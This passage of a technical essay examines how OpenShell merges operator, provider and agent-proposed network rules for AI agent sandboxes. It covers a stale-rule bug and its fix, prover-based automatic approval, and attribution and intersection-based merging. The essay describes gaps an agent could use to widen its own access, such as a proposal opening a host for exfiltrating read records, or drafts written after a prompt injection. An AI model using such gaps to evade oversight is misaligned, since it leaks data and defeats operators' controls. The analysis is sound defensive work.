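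The operator wrote nothing about GitHub, but the agent can now change things there through `api.github.com`. The program lists make this union narrower than a plain list of hosts would, since Python still cannot connect to GitHub. However, they do not fully isolate the two rules, because an agent that can run both Python and `git` can pass a file from one to the other.

### Five rules for combining the layers

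The same documentation gives five rules for composing the effective policy:

1. A provider's rule gets a key that begins with `_provider_`, followed by the name of the provider instance. OpenShell reserves these keys.
2. The gateway works out the provider rules afresh whenever a sandbox asks for its policy. It does not save them in the operator's policy.
3. If one of the operator's rules already has the same key, the gateway keeps the operator's rule and adds a number to the provider's key.
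4. The gateway puts the operator's and providers' rules in one list. If two of them cover the same endpoint, both stay.
5. A global policy, which an operator can set for every sandbox on the gateway, suppresses the provider rules.

The fourth rule makes the result a union of allows, but an operator can still deny particular requests, for example to stop an agent with GitHub write access from approving code changes. NVIDIA says a deny takes precedence over any allow. But a deny belongs to one endpoint entry, and overlapping entries from different authors stay separate, so the documentation doesn't make fully clear whether an operator's deny also limits a provider's rule for the same host. An operator who depends on such a deny should test it with the provider attached.

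An operator who wants to be certain that no provider has added a host can use a global policy, but then has to list every host that the providers need.

Renaming the provider's rule keeps it from displacing the operator's. Both survive, and the operator's keeps its key. But the third rule only makes sense if the first one can fail. If OpenShell had enforced the reserved prefix, no operator's rule could have had such a key, and the gateway would have had no collision to resolve. The merging code followed the prefix convention, but the gateway did not check the policies people saved for it, and nothing else enforced it.

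### A provider's rule in the operator's layer

OpenShell's issue 1982 came out of the review of a change that would let operators update provider profiles. The developers found two ways for a provider's rule to get into the operator's saved policy, despite the second composition rule.

An operator could cause it by copying the complete effective policy and saving the copy as the sandbox's own policy. This is an easy mistake, because someone who wants to adjust what an agent can reach will naturally start from a full list of what it can reach now.

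It could also happen in normal use. When a sandbox started, the supervisor sometimes had to add baseline settings to the policy it had received, which already included the provider rules. It then sent the result back to the gateway, which saved the whole policy as the operator's.

The next time the gateway composed the policy, it found a rule under the provider's key that appeared to be user-written. It kept that rule, as the third composition rule required, and added the current provider rule under a numbered key. At first the two rules were identical, so the duplicate did not affect access.

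The problem arose when a provider's profile changed. Suppose an operator allows `records.example` and attaches a file-sharing provider called `files`, whose profile allows `share.example` and `upload.example`. OpenShell saves a copy of the provider's rule in the operator's layer. Later, an update to the profile removes `upload.example`.

| Key | Who really wrote it | Whose rule the gateway thinks it is | Hosts |
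|---|---|---|---|
| `reports` | Operator | Operator | `records.example` |
| `_provider_files` | Provider, before the update | Operator | `share.example`, `upload.example` |
| `_provider_files_2` | Provider, after the update | Provider | `share.example` |

Write *O* for the set of hosts that the operator allowed, *P*₁ for the provider's old set and *P*₂ for its new one. The intended policy is *O* ∪ *P*₂, but the agent gets

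*O* ∪ *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂

When an update only removes hosts, every host in *P*₂ is also in *P*₁, so the result is *O* ∪ *P*₁, the policy the agent had before. Here it still includes `upload.example`, although OpenShell has reported that the update succeeded. When an update only adds hosts, *P*₂ contains every host in *P*₁ and the result is correct, so the flaw did no harm until someone tried to reduce an agent's access.

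With the documented concatenation, the new rule works but cannot remove anything from the old one. The issue describes the old rule as "shadowing" the new one, which is less accurate because it suggests that the old rule hides the new one. Under either description, a host removed in the new rule stays allowed.

Access levels should behave the same way as hosts. Between May and early June, NVIDIA changed `api.github.com` from read-write to read-only in the built-in GitHub profile. A sandbox with a saved copy of the old rule would have kept its write access. Detaching the provider would not have removed the saved copy either, because detaching affects only the rules that the gateway identifies as the provider's.

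The developers reported this as a correctness bug, and neither the issue nor the discussion of the fix mentions misuse. That classification is understandable, because the agent never gained access to a host that nobody had allowed, and no outsider had to be involved. But operators who removed a host from a profile, perhaps for security reasons, expected the agent to lose access to it and got no warning that it hadn't.

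Android's dangling permission flaw was similar in that a grant outlasted the definition it came from. OpenShell's gateway could have avoided the name collision by letting the provider's new rule overwrite the rule with the same key, but then a provider could also have replaced a rule that the operator really had written. The underlying problem was that the gateway had lost track of who had written the rule, so the sensible choice of keeping the operator's rule gave the wrong result.

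### The repair and the other ways in

The issue proposed that the gateway reject reserved keys in anything a user saves, and that the supervisor remove provider rules before sending a policy back. The gateway would also remove these rules from anything a sandbox sent, in case the supervisor had failed to. johntmyers's *fix(policy): reserve provider rule namespace* (2026) made these changes, and the project merged it on 26 June.

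If an operator tries to save a rule with a reserved key, an error message works because someone can read it and choose another name. When a supervisor is starting a sandbox, nobody is there to choose another name, and the gateway still needs the rest of the policy, so removing the provider rules is more useful than rejecting the whole policy.

Finding every place where a name can enter took several rounds of review, although refusing a name takes little code. An automated workflow called *gator* did most of the reviewing. According to NVIDIA's *Gator Gate*, it checks issues and proposed changes, then follows the valid ones until they are ready for a maintainer to approve.

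| How a rule with a reserved key could enter a policy | Who raised it | What OpenShell does after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| An operator creates a sandbox with it or saves a complete policy | The issue | Refuses the policy |
| The supervisor sends back a policy that contains it | The issue | Removes the rule before saving |
| An operator adds it as a single rule | The developer, while writing the repair | Refuses the rule |
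| An operator puts it in a global policy | Gator | Refuses the policy |
| Someone approves a stored proposal that contains it | Gator | Refuses the approval and leaves the proposal pending |

The global policy could not have caused the original bug, because it suppresses provider rules. But leaving it unchecked would have contradicted the new documentation, which said the prefix was reserved.

The more serious omission was that OpenShell didn't check for reserved keys when a stored proposal was approved. It already refused new proposals that used one, but a proposal saved before that check existed could still be waiting for a decision, and approving it would have put its rule straight into the policy. Manual, bulk and automatic approvals all went through the same function, so johntmyers put the check there. That is safer than a separate check for each kind of approval. Kyverno's developers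 had to fix their namespace check one feature at a time, and missed some.

Gator also caught two mistakes in the repair. The first version removed provider rules from both the policy the supervisor was about to enforce and the copy it sent back, which would have blocked every host that a provider had opened. A later version sent a policy back each time a sandbox with a provider started, even if there was nothing new to save. This made the supervisor more likely to overwrite a change an operator was making at the same moment. In the merged version, the supervisor sends a policy back only when it has added baseline settings, and it removes the provider rules only from that copy.

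The fix does not clean up policies that already contain a saved provider rule. Gator asked for this cleanup and listed tests for it, including one to confirm that detaching a provider removes all of its access. johntmyers replied that the work was out of scope because the project assumed no such policies existed and did not support them. The developer also removed a test that had expected both the saved rule and the current one to remain.

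That assumption is hard to reconcile with the issue, which showed OpenShell creating such a policy during a normal startup. The decision may have been reasonable for beta software, where people can delete a sandbox and make another. But upgrading alone does not fix an affected sandbox. The old rule stays until someone removes it or replaces the sandbox. The repair deliberately still allows people to remove the rule. The final automated review mentioned the old policies again, but only as a caution that did not block the merge.

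After the repair, a key that begins with `_provider_` is fairly good evidence that the gateway generated the rule, at least in a policy saved since then. It is weaker evidence than a signature on the policy, and it covers only the name. If an operator copies a provider's hosts into a rule named `file_sharing`, the gateway correctly treats that rule as the operator's, and the rule will stay when the provider drops a host. Two provider instances can still get the same key, and the gateway still adds a number to one of them. This is harmless because the gateway generates both rules afresh, so neither can go stale.

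### Rules that the agent proposes

zredlined (2026) wrote the first version of agent proposals, which the project merged on 9 May. In its demonstration, an agent running OpenAI's Codex met a refusal, drafted a rule, waited for a developer to approve it and then wrote a file to GitHub. The whole exchange took about two minutes.

When OpenShell refuses a web request that it can inspect, it returns the host, port, program, method and path, which the agent can copy into its draft rule. In the example NVIDIA recommends following, the draft lets GitHub's command-line tool update files in one folder of one repository. OpenShell can also draft rules itself by grouping the connections it has refused. If it has no sample requests, those drafts let a program connect to a host and port without limiting what the program may do there.

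A developer who rejects a draft can give a reason, such as asking for a smaller folder, and OpenShell passes that reason to the agent so it can try again. Even after a developer approves a draft, OpenShell blocks any host in it that has a private, internal address until a developer lists that address separately.

Agents can only propose additional rules. In the earlier monthly report example, the agent offered to give up its access to the customer records once it had read them. An agent can't request that through OpenShell's proposal system, so its contributions can only widen the effective policy.

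### Approval with a prover

Having a person approve every draft is slow if an agent works for hours and meets many refusals. zredlined's *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (2026) proposed letting the gateway approve some drafts. The proposal relies on a *prover*, a program that uses formal logic to work out what a policy permits without trying sample requests.

The proposal also barred agents from using keys that begin with `_provider_`. OpenShell may merge a new rule into an existing one that covers the same endpoint, but it doesn't do this with provider rules, so that an agent's addition stays separate and the prover can identify exactly what it adds. An agent that could refer to a provider's rule by its key would bypass that exception. The developers wrote this check against the agent, the least trusted of the three authors, about a month before they enforced the same restriction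 on operators and supervisors, the trusted parties through whom the bug in issue 1982 came.

For each draft, the gateway runs the prover on the current effective policy, including its provider rules, and again on the policy with the draft merged in. If *F* stands for the set of findings in a policy, the gateway looks at

new findings = *F*(after) − *F*(before)

It approves the draft automatically only if this set is empty and an operator has turned on automatic approval. A draft with any of four kinds of finding goes to a reviewer.

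| Finding | What the draft would permit | Why someone should look |
|---|---|---|
| `link_local_reach` | Connecting to an address that works only on the local network link | Cloud platforms often supply credentials from such addresses |
| `l7_bypass_credentialed` | Connecting to a host with a program whose traffic the proxy cannot inspect, such as `ssh`, when the sandbox has a credential for that host | The proxy cannot limit what the program does there |
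| `credential_reach_expansion` | Connecting a program for the first time to a host for which the sandbox has a credential | The program could act with that credential |
| `capability_expansion` | Using a new HTTP method on such a host | A program that could only read might now write |

The findings have no severity grades. An earlier version of the code had them, but OpenShell's design discussion argues that a prover lacks the context to assign them, because writing to GitHub is normal in a task that publishes software and suspicious in one that only analyses it. The discussion also argues that the agent's account of its own request is not enough, because a confused or compromised agent could understate what a rule would permit. The prover avoids this problem by working from the rule itself.

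In a recorded demonstration, the agent asked to upload one file to GitHub with the program `curl`. The summary for the reviewer named only `curl`, but the prover reported that Codex's own program would also gain access to the host. A script gave the approval, so the demonstration did not test how well people use this information.

OpenShell defaults to manual approval if nobody has chosen a mode or if it does not recognise the stored value. During review, a developer pointed out that a misspelt mode would silently mean manual approval, so zredlined made OpenShell reject misspellings on entry but kept the safe fallback. An operator can set the mode for one sandbox or for the whole gateway, and the gateway's setting takes precedence. A company can therefore require manual approval everywhere, but a gateway set to automatic also overrides a sandbox set to manual.

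### What automatic approval misses

zredlined describes a draft with no new findings as "provably safe under the model", and the last three words are important. Three of the four findings concern hosts for which the sandbox has a credential. Unless it involves a local-link address, a draft that opens a host without one produces no finding, and the proposal's tests require the gateway to approve it. In the demonstration, the gateway took about a second to approve a request to read a public file this way.

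Reading a public file is harmless, but the same route could recreate the risky combination in the monthly-report example. Suppose the operator has allowed `records.example` and has not attached the file-sharing service. If the agent proposes `share.example`, the sandbox has no credential for that host, and with automatic approval on, the rule takes effect without anyone reading it. The prover's four questions are mostly about what an agent can do with credentials, and none covers where it can send what it has already read.

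The model also treats every credential alike. It records that the sandbox has a GitHub token but not whether that token allows writes, so it may flag a change that GitHub would have blocked anyway. zredlined left this for later work, along with having a language model review each proposal's context.

An operator who turns on automatic approval endorses every rule that the prover passes, including rules the agent drafts after a prompt injection, whereas a person who approves a single draft endorses only that rule. Both arrangements violate Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that no part of a policy come from a model's output, but automatic approval departs from it much further. For an agent that handles confidential data, manual approval is the better choice unless something else limits the hosts the agent can add.

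### From draft to current design

zredlined's change was still a draft on 28 May 2026, but OpenShell soon included the main parts of it. The read-only GitHub profile in NVIDIA's guide of 7 June was one of its proposals, meant to send requests for write access through the approval process. By 25 June, automatic approval was among the existing routes that johntmyers had to close to reserved keys. When OpenShell approves a draft automatically, the proposal has it log that fact, along with whether the agent or OpenShell wrote the draft and which setting allowed the approval.

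In May, NVIDIA's documentation listed running the prover when a sandbox starts as future work. In October, NVIDIA gave the prover a broader role, naming it as one of OpenShell's four main components and saying that it checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling set by the organisation. If that ceiling left out `share.example`, the check would catch the proposal that the four findings miss.

That kind of check tests whether one policy permits everything that another permits. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) explains how to express an OpenShell policy as logical formulas so that a solver can run such checks. Watson (zredlined on GitHub) draws on earlier work at AWS that proved properties of its access policies. In August, the same research group had published a prototype that uses AI to approve policy changes during long tasks.

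In November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell was adopting Cedar, an existing language for access rules. One reason is that comparison between Cedar policies is decidable, meaning a program can always work out whether one policy permits more than another. Raman also sees Cedar as a route to temporal policies, which could make a decision depend on what happened earlier. Such a rule might let an agent reach `share.example` only if it had not yet read the customer records. Kaptein and colleagues found that ordinary access control cannot make this distinction.

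## Recording who wrote each rule

OpenShell kept allowing access to a removed host because its gateway treated a provider's old rule as one of the operator's. *Attribution*, a reliable record of who wrote each rule, kept by the software that enforces the policy, would have prevented this.

### Who said it, and who may decide

Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for deciding whether to grant a request that may have passed through several machines. Its basic statement is "*A* says *s*". Here *A* is a principal, which can be a person, a machine, a group or a cryptographic key, and *s* is a claim or a request. Saying something does not make it so. The system accepts *s* only if *A* has authority over the matter, which the logic writes as

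*A* controls *s*, short for (*A* says *s*) ⊃ *s*

where ⊃ means "implies". An access list for *s* is a list of such entries, one for each principal that the system trusts on *s*. The logic also has a relation *A* ⇒ *B*, pronounced "*A* speaks for *B*", which lets the system treat anything *A* says as coming from *B*. A key speaks for its owner in this sense.

One of the paper's derivations adapts easily to the monthly-report example. The file-sharing provider *P* sends a rule *r*, "the agent may connect to `share.example`", signed with a key *K*. The operator trusts a registry *S* to match keys with their owners.

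| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S* says (*K* ⇒ *P*) | A certificate from the registry |
| 2 | *S* controls (*K* ⇒ *P*) | The operator trusts the registry on this |
| 3 | *K* ⇒ *P* | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | *K* says *r* | The signature on the rule |
| 5 | *P* says *r* | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | *P* controls *r* | The operator lets the provider open its own host |
| 7 | *r* | Steps 5 and 6 |

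Suppose the provider also sends a validly signed rule that opens `records.example`. The software can again conclude that *P* said it, but the operator has made no entry like step 6 for that host, so the derivation stops and the host stays closed.

The logic also covers second-hand statements. If a workstation *B* reports that a user *A* wants a file deleted, the file server has evidence only that *B* says *A* says so, which Abadi and colleagues call "*B* quoting *A*". This does not prove that *A* delegated anything to *B*, although the server may still trust *B*'s reports. If *A* has also signed a delegation certificate, the server can conclude the stronger "*B* for *A*". OpenShell's gateway did not make this distinction when it saved rules from its supervisor as the operator's own.

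Someone can have authority over a matter without having authority to appoint others. Abadi and colleagues decided against a general axiom that would let every principal choose who speaks for it, because any member of a group could then add new members. Similarly, a provider that may write rules for its own hosts should not automatically be able to authorize others to write them.

The logic leaves out time, including expiry dates and how a principal can tell a fresh message from a replayed one. A rule that the provider signed last year and has since withdrawn would still pass all seven steps. The stale rule in OpenShell was of this kind, so a useful record needs a version or an expiry date as well as an author.

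### Names that belong to a key

Two authors can still choose the same name for different things. Butler Lampson, one of the logic's four authors, and Ron Rivest addressed this in their naming system, SDSI (Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure). *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) adopted SDSI's names for SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), an experimental standard for certificates that grant permissions.

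In SDSI, every name is local to the public key of whoever defined it, so George's "fred" and Alice's "fred" are separate names and may refer to different people. If George's Fred has named someone "sam", George can call that person "fred sam". A full name, which works anywhere, starts with a public key, or a short fingerprint computed from it, followed by the local names. Each key is unique, so two authors' names can't collide, and nobody has to run a central register of names.

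If a policy merger used such names, an operator and a provider could each label a rule `reports`, and neither rule would displace the other. The provider could not define a name in the operator's space without the operator's private key. On Android, this arrangement would have let two developers use the same permission name without either app blocking the other.

An author can still attach one name to several keys. SPKI allows this as a way to define groups, so software that expects a single match has to check that there is only one. People can also misread full names. Ellison and colleagues warn that someone scanning long identifiers will notice the familiar part and pay less attention to the rest. A reviewer who sees two rules called `reports` could easily overlook the difference between their keys.

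SPKI therefore avoids basing access on names by letting a certificate grant a permission directly to a key. If one certificate gave the permission to a name and a second tied the name to a key, an attacker who corrupted either issuer could gain access. With a direct grant, a false name can mislead an investigator but can't give anyone access. Anyone can sign a certificate, but it has an effect only if its authority traces back to an entry in the resource owner's access list.

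Ellison and colleagues illustrate this with a firewall for the US Defense Department. A central list of everyone allowed through would need a second list of who may edit it, because someone in the Army should not decide on access for the Navy. The second list would need editors too. With SPKI, the firewall holds one entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs permissions for subordinates, who sign permissions for theirs, and the chain of signatures shows who granted what.

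SPKI also handles withdrawn permissions more strictly than OpenShell did. Its designers rejected revocation lists that circulate without a schedule, because an attacker could keep using a withdrawn permission by blocking delivery of the newest list. A certificate that depends on a revocation list is invalid without a current list. OpenShell's supervisor, as NVIDIA described it in June, kept using its last working rules when it couldn't get an update.

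### Field owners in Kubernetes

Kubernetes records authorship more simply, without signatures. Several programs often edit the same object, such as the description of how many copies of a program to run. Under the older method, the command-line tool `kubectl` could reset that number from 5 to 3 without warning, even if an automatic scaler had just raised it to 5. Kubernetes' *KEP-555* (2018), the design proposal for a replacement, lists this kind of problem: "Alice applies something, then Bob applies something: surprise!"

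The replacement, *Server-Side Apply*, became stable in version 1.22 in 2021. A client submits only the fields it needs to set, and the API server records the client as the *manager* of those fields. If another client applies a different value, the API server rejects the change and reports a conflict. The table combines two tests from LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026), in which managers called `kubectl` and `helm` (after a popular installation tool) both set the number of copies.

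| Action | Copies afterwards | Recorded manager |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl` applies a file that asks for 3 | 3 | `kubectl` |
| `helm` applies a file that asks for 5 | 3, because the API server refuses the change | `kubectl` |
| `helm` applies a file that asks for 3 | 3 | Both |
| `kubectl` applies a file that omits the number | 3 | `helm` |
| `helm` applies a file that omits the number | 1, the default | Nobody |

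The error in the second row names the field and its current manager. The person using `helm` can then leave the number out, accept 3 and share management of the field, or force the change. Forcing it makes `helm` the only manager.

The last two rows are the most relevant to merged policies. The API server records who asked for each value, so it can remove a value once nobody still asks for it. If a provider's host list worked this way, a new version without `upload.example` would end access to that host unless another author had also asked for it.

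Only apply requests can cause a conflict. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, an ordinary update to the same field always goes through, and the client that made it becomes the manager. LearnKube changed the number from 3 to 5 this way without an error. Kubernetes recommends that controllers always force their changes to objects they own and manage, since a controller may have no way to resolve a conflict. According to the design proposal, the feature is meant to help programs and people cooperate. It does not stop a client that ignores the record.

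The records can also make up as much as 60% of an object's size. `kubectl` hides them by default, and Kubernetes' *KEP-5958* (2026) proposes letting clients opt out of receiving them.

### Labels that anyone can write

In LearnKube's conflict test, the tester entered Helm as the manager's name in a `kubectl` command without running Helm, and the Kubernetes API server accepted it. For other updates, the API server can take the name from a header that the client also writes. A client with permission to edit an object can erase all of the object's ownership records with an ordinary update. If a policy merger relied on records like these, a provider could mark its own rule as the operator's.

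To prevent this, the software can record the identity it verified when the author connected and ignore any identity the author wrote in the rule. Kubernetes already has the verified identity, because its API server must identify the account behind each request to check its roles.

Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes a similar arrangement for companies that switch between AI agents. The agent's software only proposes actions. A separate *host*, which the company controls, decides on each one and records the authenticated source of the decision, the version of the policy behind it and when it expires. The host must also distinguish a person's approval from an automatic one. If a manager approves a purchase order and the agent then changes the delivery address, the host must get a new decision. The paper presents a design without an implementation and assumes that nobody can secretly alter the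 host's records.

Verifying the account that sent a rule does not always identify who wrote it, because several people may share the account or a program may pass on rules that others wrote. For example, OpenShell's supervisor could have proved its own identity to the gateway and still sent rules written by someone else. The software should therefore store both the sender and the claimed author, as in "*B* quoting *A*", and decide separately whether to trust the sender's claim about who wrote the rule.

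### Showing the source of a setting

Attribution also helps administrators if they can see it. Chrome's policy page lists the source of each setting, such as the device's own management system or Google's cloud console. Windows can produce a report that names the Group Policy Object that each setting came from. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every permission rule and its settings file, according to Anthropic.

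These displays can reveal a rule that allows too much before anyone uses it. AWS's error messages identify a policy only after it has blocked a request.

The name of a settings file does not show who wrote each rule in it, or which rules the software generated. A whole team may edit a project's settings file, and Claude Code itself writes rules when a user chooses "Yes, don't ask again". Approving one compound command this way can save up to five rules, one for each part that needed approval. For a shared file, the project's Git history can help, but Git accepts whatever author name its user has configured unless the team also requires signatures.

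### A signed policy for OpenShell

On 3 June 2026, Vavili of NVIDIA proposed letting OpenShell take its policies from outside the gateway. The proposal, *docs(rfc): add Policy subsystem (RFC 0005)* (Vavili, 2026), is a request for comments (RFC), a design put forward for discussion. Some companies want a central authority to write and sign the policy, and want auditors to be able to check which policy was in force. OpenShell's existing system could not offer this because the gateway both stored and controlled the policies.

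In the text of the proposal, *RFC 0005*, by dvavili (Vavili's name on GitHub), the gateway connects to a *driver*, a separate program that the operator runs. For each new sandbox, the driver returns a complete policy with a fingerprint of its contents and, optionally, a signature. The gateway keeps its own list of trusted keys, so a driver can't supply the key that the gateway uses to check it. The proposal promises that the enforced policy will be authentic, complete and unaltered:

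- **Authentic.** If the operator has set up a list of trusted keys, the gateway checks every policy's signature against it and refuses to start the sandbox if the check fails.
- **Complete.** The gateway passes the policy on without editing, filtering or merging it. If the supervisor can't enforce every rule, the sandbox doesn't start.
- **Unaltered.** If the driver does not permit changes, the gateway refuses all of them, including rules that the agent proposes.

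This protects attribution by eliminating merging. The central authority is the only author of the policy, and a provider's rule can take effect only if the authority has included it. The agent can no longer get new access by proposing a rule, and Vavili left open whether an approved proposal could go back to the authority for signing.

The other developers had doubts. One wanted OpenShell's own database to remain the authoritative record, because the gateway assembles each policy when a sandbox needs it and the prover also needs the data. Drew Newberry, an NVIDIA developer, asked whether the gateway could keep storing the policies and leave only the signing to an outside program. A reviewer also asked for examples of how an attacker might compromise the gateway and what an outside policy source would then protect.

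Under the proposal, tampering should be evident even if the gateway is compromised, but the gateway itself checks the signature and records the fingerprint. A compromised gateway could enforce one policy and log the fingerprint of another. An auditor could then confirm that the authority had signed the logged policy, but not that the sandbox had run under it. The auditor could confirm that only if the supervisor also checked the signature.

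### The interceptors that replaced it

johntmyers closed RFC 0005 on 23 June without merging it, in favour of a proposal that Newberry had opened a week earlier. Newberry (2026), in *rfc-0010*, describes *gateway interceptors*, outside services that can inspect, change or reject certain requests before the gateway acts on them. A first version followed on 25 June as a draft, Newberry's *feat(interceptors): initial gateway interceptor implementation and reference example* (2026). The feature has since shipped, and NVIDIA includes it in the documentation for OpenShell 0.1.2.

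| | RFC 0005 | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Where the policy is stored | Outside the gateway | In the gateway |
| What checks a signature on it | The gateway, with its own list of keys | The interceptor, if its developer has written a check |
| Whether other authors' rules can be added | No | Yes, unless an interceptor prevents it |
| Status | Closed without merging | Available |

NVIDIA's *Gateway Interceptors* describes an example that applies a signed policy to every new sandbox and rejects attempts to weaken that policy. The gateway sends the interceptor the identity of the authenticated user or program that made each request, so an interceptor can apply different rules to different authors.

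An interceptor's developer declares its *bindings*, each of which pairs a gateway operation, such as creating a sandbox, with the stages at which the interceptor may act. The developer also chooses an ID for each binding. In two of the three modes, the operator lists the permitted operations and stages, and the gateway matches bindings by operation instead of by ID, so renaming a binding does not change its authority. But the default mode, which exists for compatibility, accepts any valid binding the interceptor declares unless the operator narrows it. NVIDIA recommends the other two modes wherever an interceptor's authority matters to security.

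Interceptors can also supply provider profiles. If two sources offer profiles with the same ID, the gateway reports an error instead of letting one replace the other, and someone has to resolve the clash. The gateway converts IDs to a standard form before comparing them, so it catches duplicates even if they are spelled differently.

The gateway trusts all profiles from a configured interceptor without verifying any signatures attached to them. An operator who chose interceptors for the assurance promised in RFC 0005 would have to build the signature checks and protect the interceptor as carefully as the gateway.

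Interceptors can also miss operations. They can act only on those that OpenShell's developers have listed, and new operations must be added to the list. The operator must also identify every operation that could weaken the policy. Kyverno had a similar problem when each new way of referring to an object needed its own check. The gateway does not yet give interceptors the current state, so an interceptor that compares a change with the existing policy must get that policy from another source.

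Attribution also depends on the gateway identifying its callers. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, prevented gateways from starting unless the operator had configured a way to authenticate callers.

### A valid signature on a bad rule

A signature shows which key signed a rule, but not whether the rule is wise. An operator who means to allow access to one host may sign a rule that allows access to a thousand. Under RFC 0005, OpenShell would have enforced that rule exactly, and nobody could have narrowed it at the gateway until the authority issued a new policy. A signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner read the rule. Ellison and colleagues discuss people who lend out a private key or set up a service that signs for others. If an agent could get such a service to sign its proposals, the service would be a confused deputy.

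Even careful authors can sign rules that are dangerous together, such as the operator's rule for `records.example` and the provider's rule for `share.example`.

Recording who wrote each rule is still useful because many other checks depend on it. Step 6 in the derivation limits trust in the provider to its own host, and the software can't apply that limit without knowing that the provider wrote the rule. If a provider's key leaks, the operator can find and withdraw every rule signed with it without reviewing the entire policy. Showing the authors side by side would also let a reviewer see that the two hosts came from different parties and ask whether anyone had considered them together.

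### Copies of the merged policy

Even an accurate record can mislead when someone saves merged output as new input. Suppose OpenShell tracked hosts the way Server-Side Apply tracks fields. An operator who exported the complete policy, changed one line and applied the result would become a joint manager of every host in it. If the provider later dropped `upload.example`, the host would stay open because the operator would still be listed as a manager. The record would correctly show that the operator had submitted the host, but not that they had only meant to change one other line.

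The Kubernetes documentation describes another way to lose track of authors. The designer of an object type can change a group of settings from having one manager for the whole group to having a separate manager for each setting. After that change, the API server can't determine who should own the individual settings, so other clients can change them without a conflict.

OpenShell's ban on saving rules under reserved keys does not stop someone from copying hosts into a rule with an ordinary name. A more thorough defence is to let people view the merged policy but edit only their own layer. An operator who wants to change one line then has no reason to copy the provider's rules.

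Signing each rule separately would also help, because an exact copy would keep the provider's signature and software could still identify the true author. But the copy's signature would remain valid after the provider withdrew the rule. The software would need an expiry date or a check with the provider, as in SPKI, and an agent might lose access it legitimately needs whenever that check is unavailable.

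## Merges that can only narrow access

In the monthly-report example, the operator's and the provider's rules were dangerous only when combined. A second group of defences changes how layers are merged, so that adding a layer can remove access but never grant it. The worst a carelessly written or malicious layer can then do is block useful work, which is a serious problem.

### Two tests for a combining rule

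In 2002, Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati published an algebra for composing access control policies. In it, a policy is a set of authorisations, each of which lets some subject perform some action on some object. Policies are merged with set operations such as union, intersection or subtraction. If *O* is the operator's set and *P* is the provider's, *O* ∩ *P* never contains anything outside *O*, whatever the provider writes, but *O* ∪ *P* can.

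Four years later, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proposed properties for judging how easy a policy language is to reason about. The properties concern what happens when a request carries more information, when a policy grows, and when someone takes a policy apart. Applied to merged agent policies, the last two suggest these tests:

- **Growth.** Adding a layer should never turn a refusal into a permission.
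- **Decomposition.** Anyone who knows each layer's own decision should be able to work out the merged decision.

When the most specific match wins, adding a rule can widen access. If an operator denies every host ending in `.example` and a provider allows `share.example`, the provider's rule wins, so adding it turns a refusal into a permission. The result also can't be predicted from the two decisions alone. If the operator instead denies `share.example` by name and the provider allows every host ending in `.example`, the operator still denies `share.example` and the provider still allows it, but the deny wins.

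Intersection passes both tests, but deny-overrides passes the growth test only if every layer either allows or denies every request. If the operator's layer has no rule for a host, a provider's allow rule can grant access to it.

### Composing two policies

An agent's policy contains more than permissions. It may also set a spending limit or require a person's approval. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define a merge that narrows seven such parts at once. If the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two policies, four of the parts combine as

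(*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, min(*B*₁, *B*₂), *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂, *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂)

where *T* is the set of tools, *B* is the budget, *h* is 1 if a person must approve and 0 if not, ∨ means "or", and *E* is the set of facts the software must record. The table applies the full rule to invented policies for the monthly report.

| Part | Operator | File-sharing provider | Merged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | Medium | High | High |
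| Tools | Read records, write report, upload file | Upload file, delete file | Upload file |
| Data | Customer records, reports | Reports | Reports |
| Budget | $20 | $5 | $5 |
| Saved output | No requirement | Save a draft before spending 70% of the budget | Save a draft before spending 70% of the budget |
| Person's approval | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Facts to record | Caller, cost | Caller, file name | Caller, cost, file name |

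The list of facts to record grows because each entry is a duty, and a policy with more duties is stricter.

Tripathi and colleagues prove that the merged policy is at least as strict as each input in every part, and that it is the least strict policy with that property, so the merge adds no restriction of its own. The proofs are short because each part is merged with a simple operation, such as an intersection or a minimum. The order of merging makes no difference, and merging the same policy twice has no further effect.

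If OpenShell had merged policies by intersection, its saved copy of a provider's old rule could not have kept a removed host open. The old rule would have blocked any host the provider had since added, but someone would probably have noticed the refusal.

When an agent starts several helpers at once, taking the smaller budget for each one doesn't keep their total spending within what the agent has left. An agent with $5 left could start three helpers with a limit of $5 each, and together they could spend $15. The algebra therefore also requires that the amounts reserved for the agent and its helpers add up to no more than the agent has left.

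### What the proofs assume

The proofs concern policies and facts that the software has represented correctly. Tripathi and colleagues divide the chance of an unsafe action getting through into two parts:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(the facts are wrong) + Pr(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The algebra addresses only the second. Mislabelled documents, out-of-date tool descriptions and name collisions belong to the first. If both authors list a tool called `search` but mean tools on different servers, an intersection of names keeps `search` and may give the agent a tool that only one author meant to allow.

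The proofs also do not show that the policies cover every risk or that an agent cannot bypass the check. Tripathi and colleagues leave for future work whether the guarantees still hold after a policy changes, which matters because agents' policies change often.

They tested an implementation on 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke a policy, and compared it with a system that checked only users' roles and a list of allowed tools.

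| Measure | Roles and tool list | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held for a check | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe actions stopped or held by mistake | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time for each check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The paper attributes the 44 unsafe actions that still got through to wrong or missing facts, in line with the formula. The new system also checked things the older one ignored, such as data labels and budgets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way it merged policies. The paper's authors also built the test cases.

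### A ceiling for proposals

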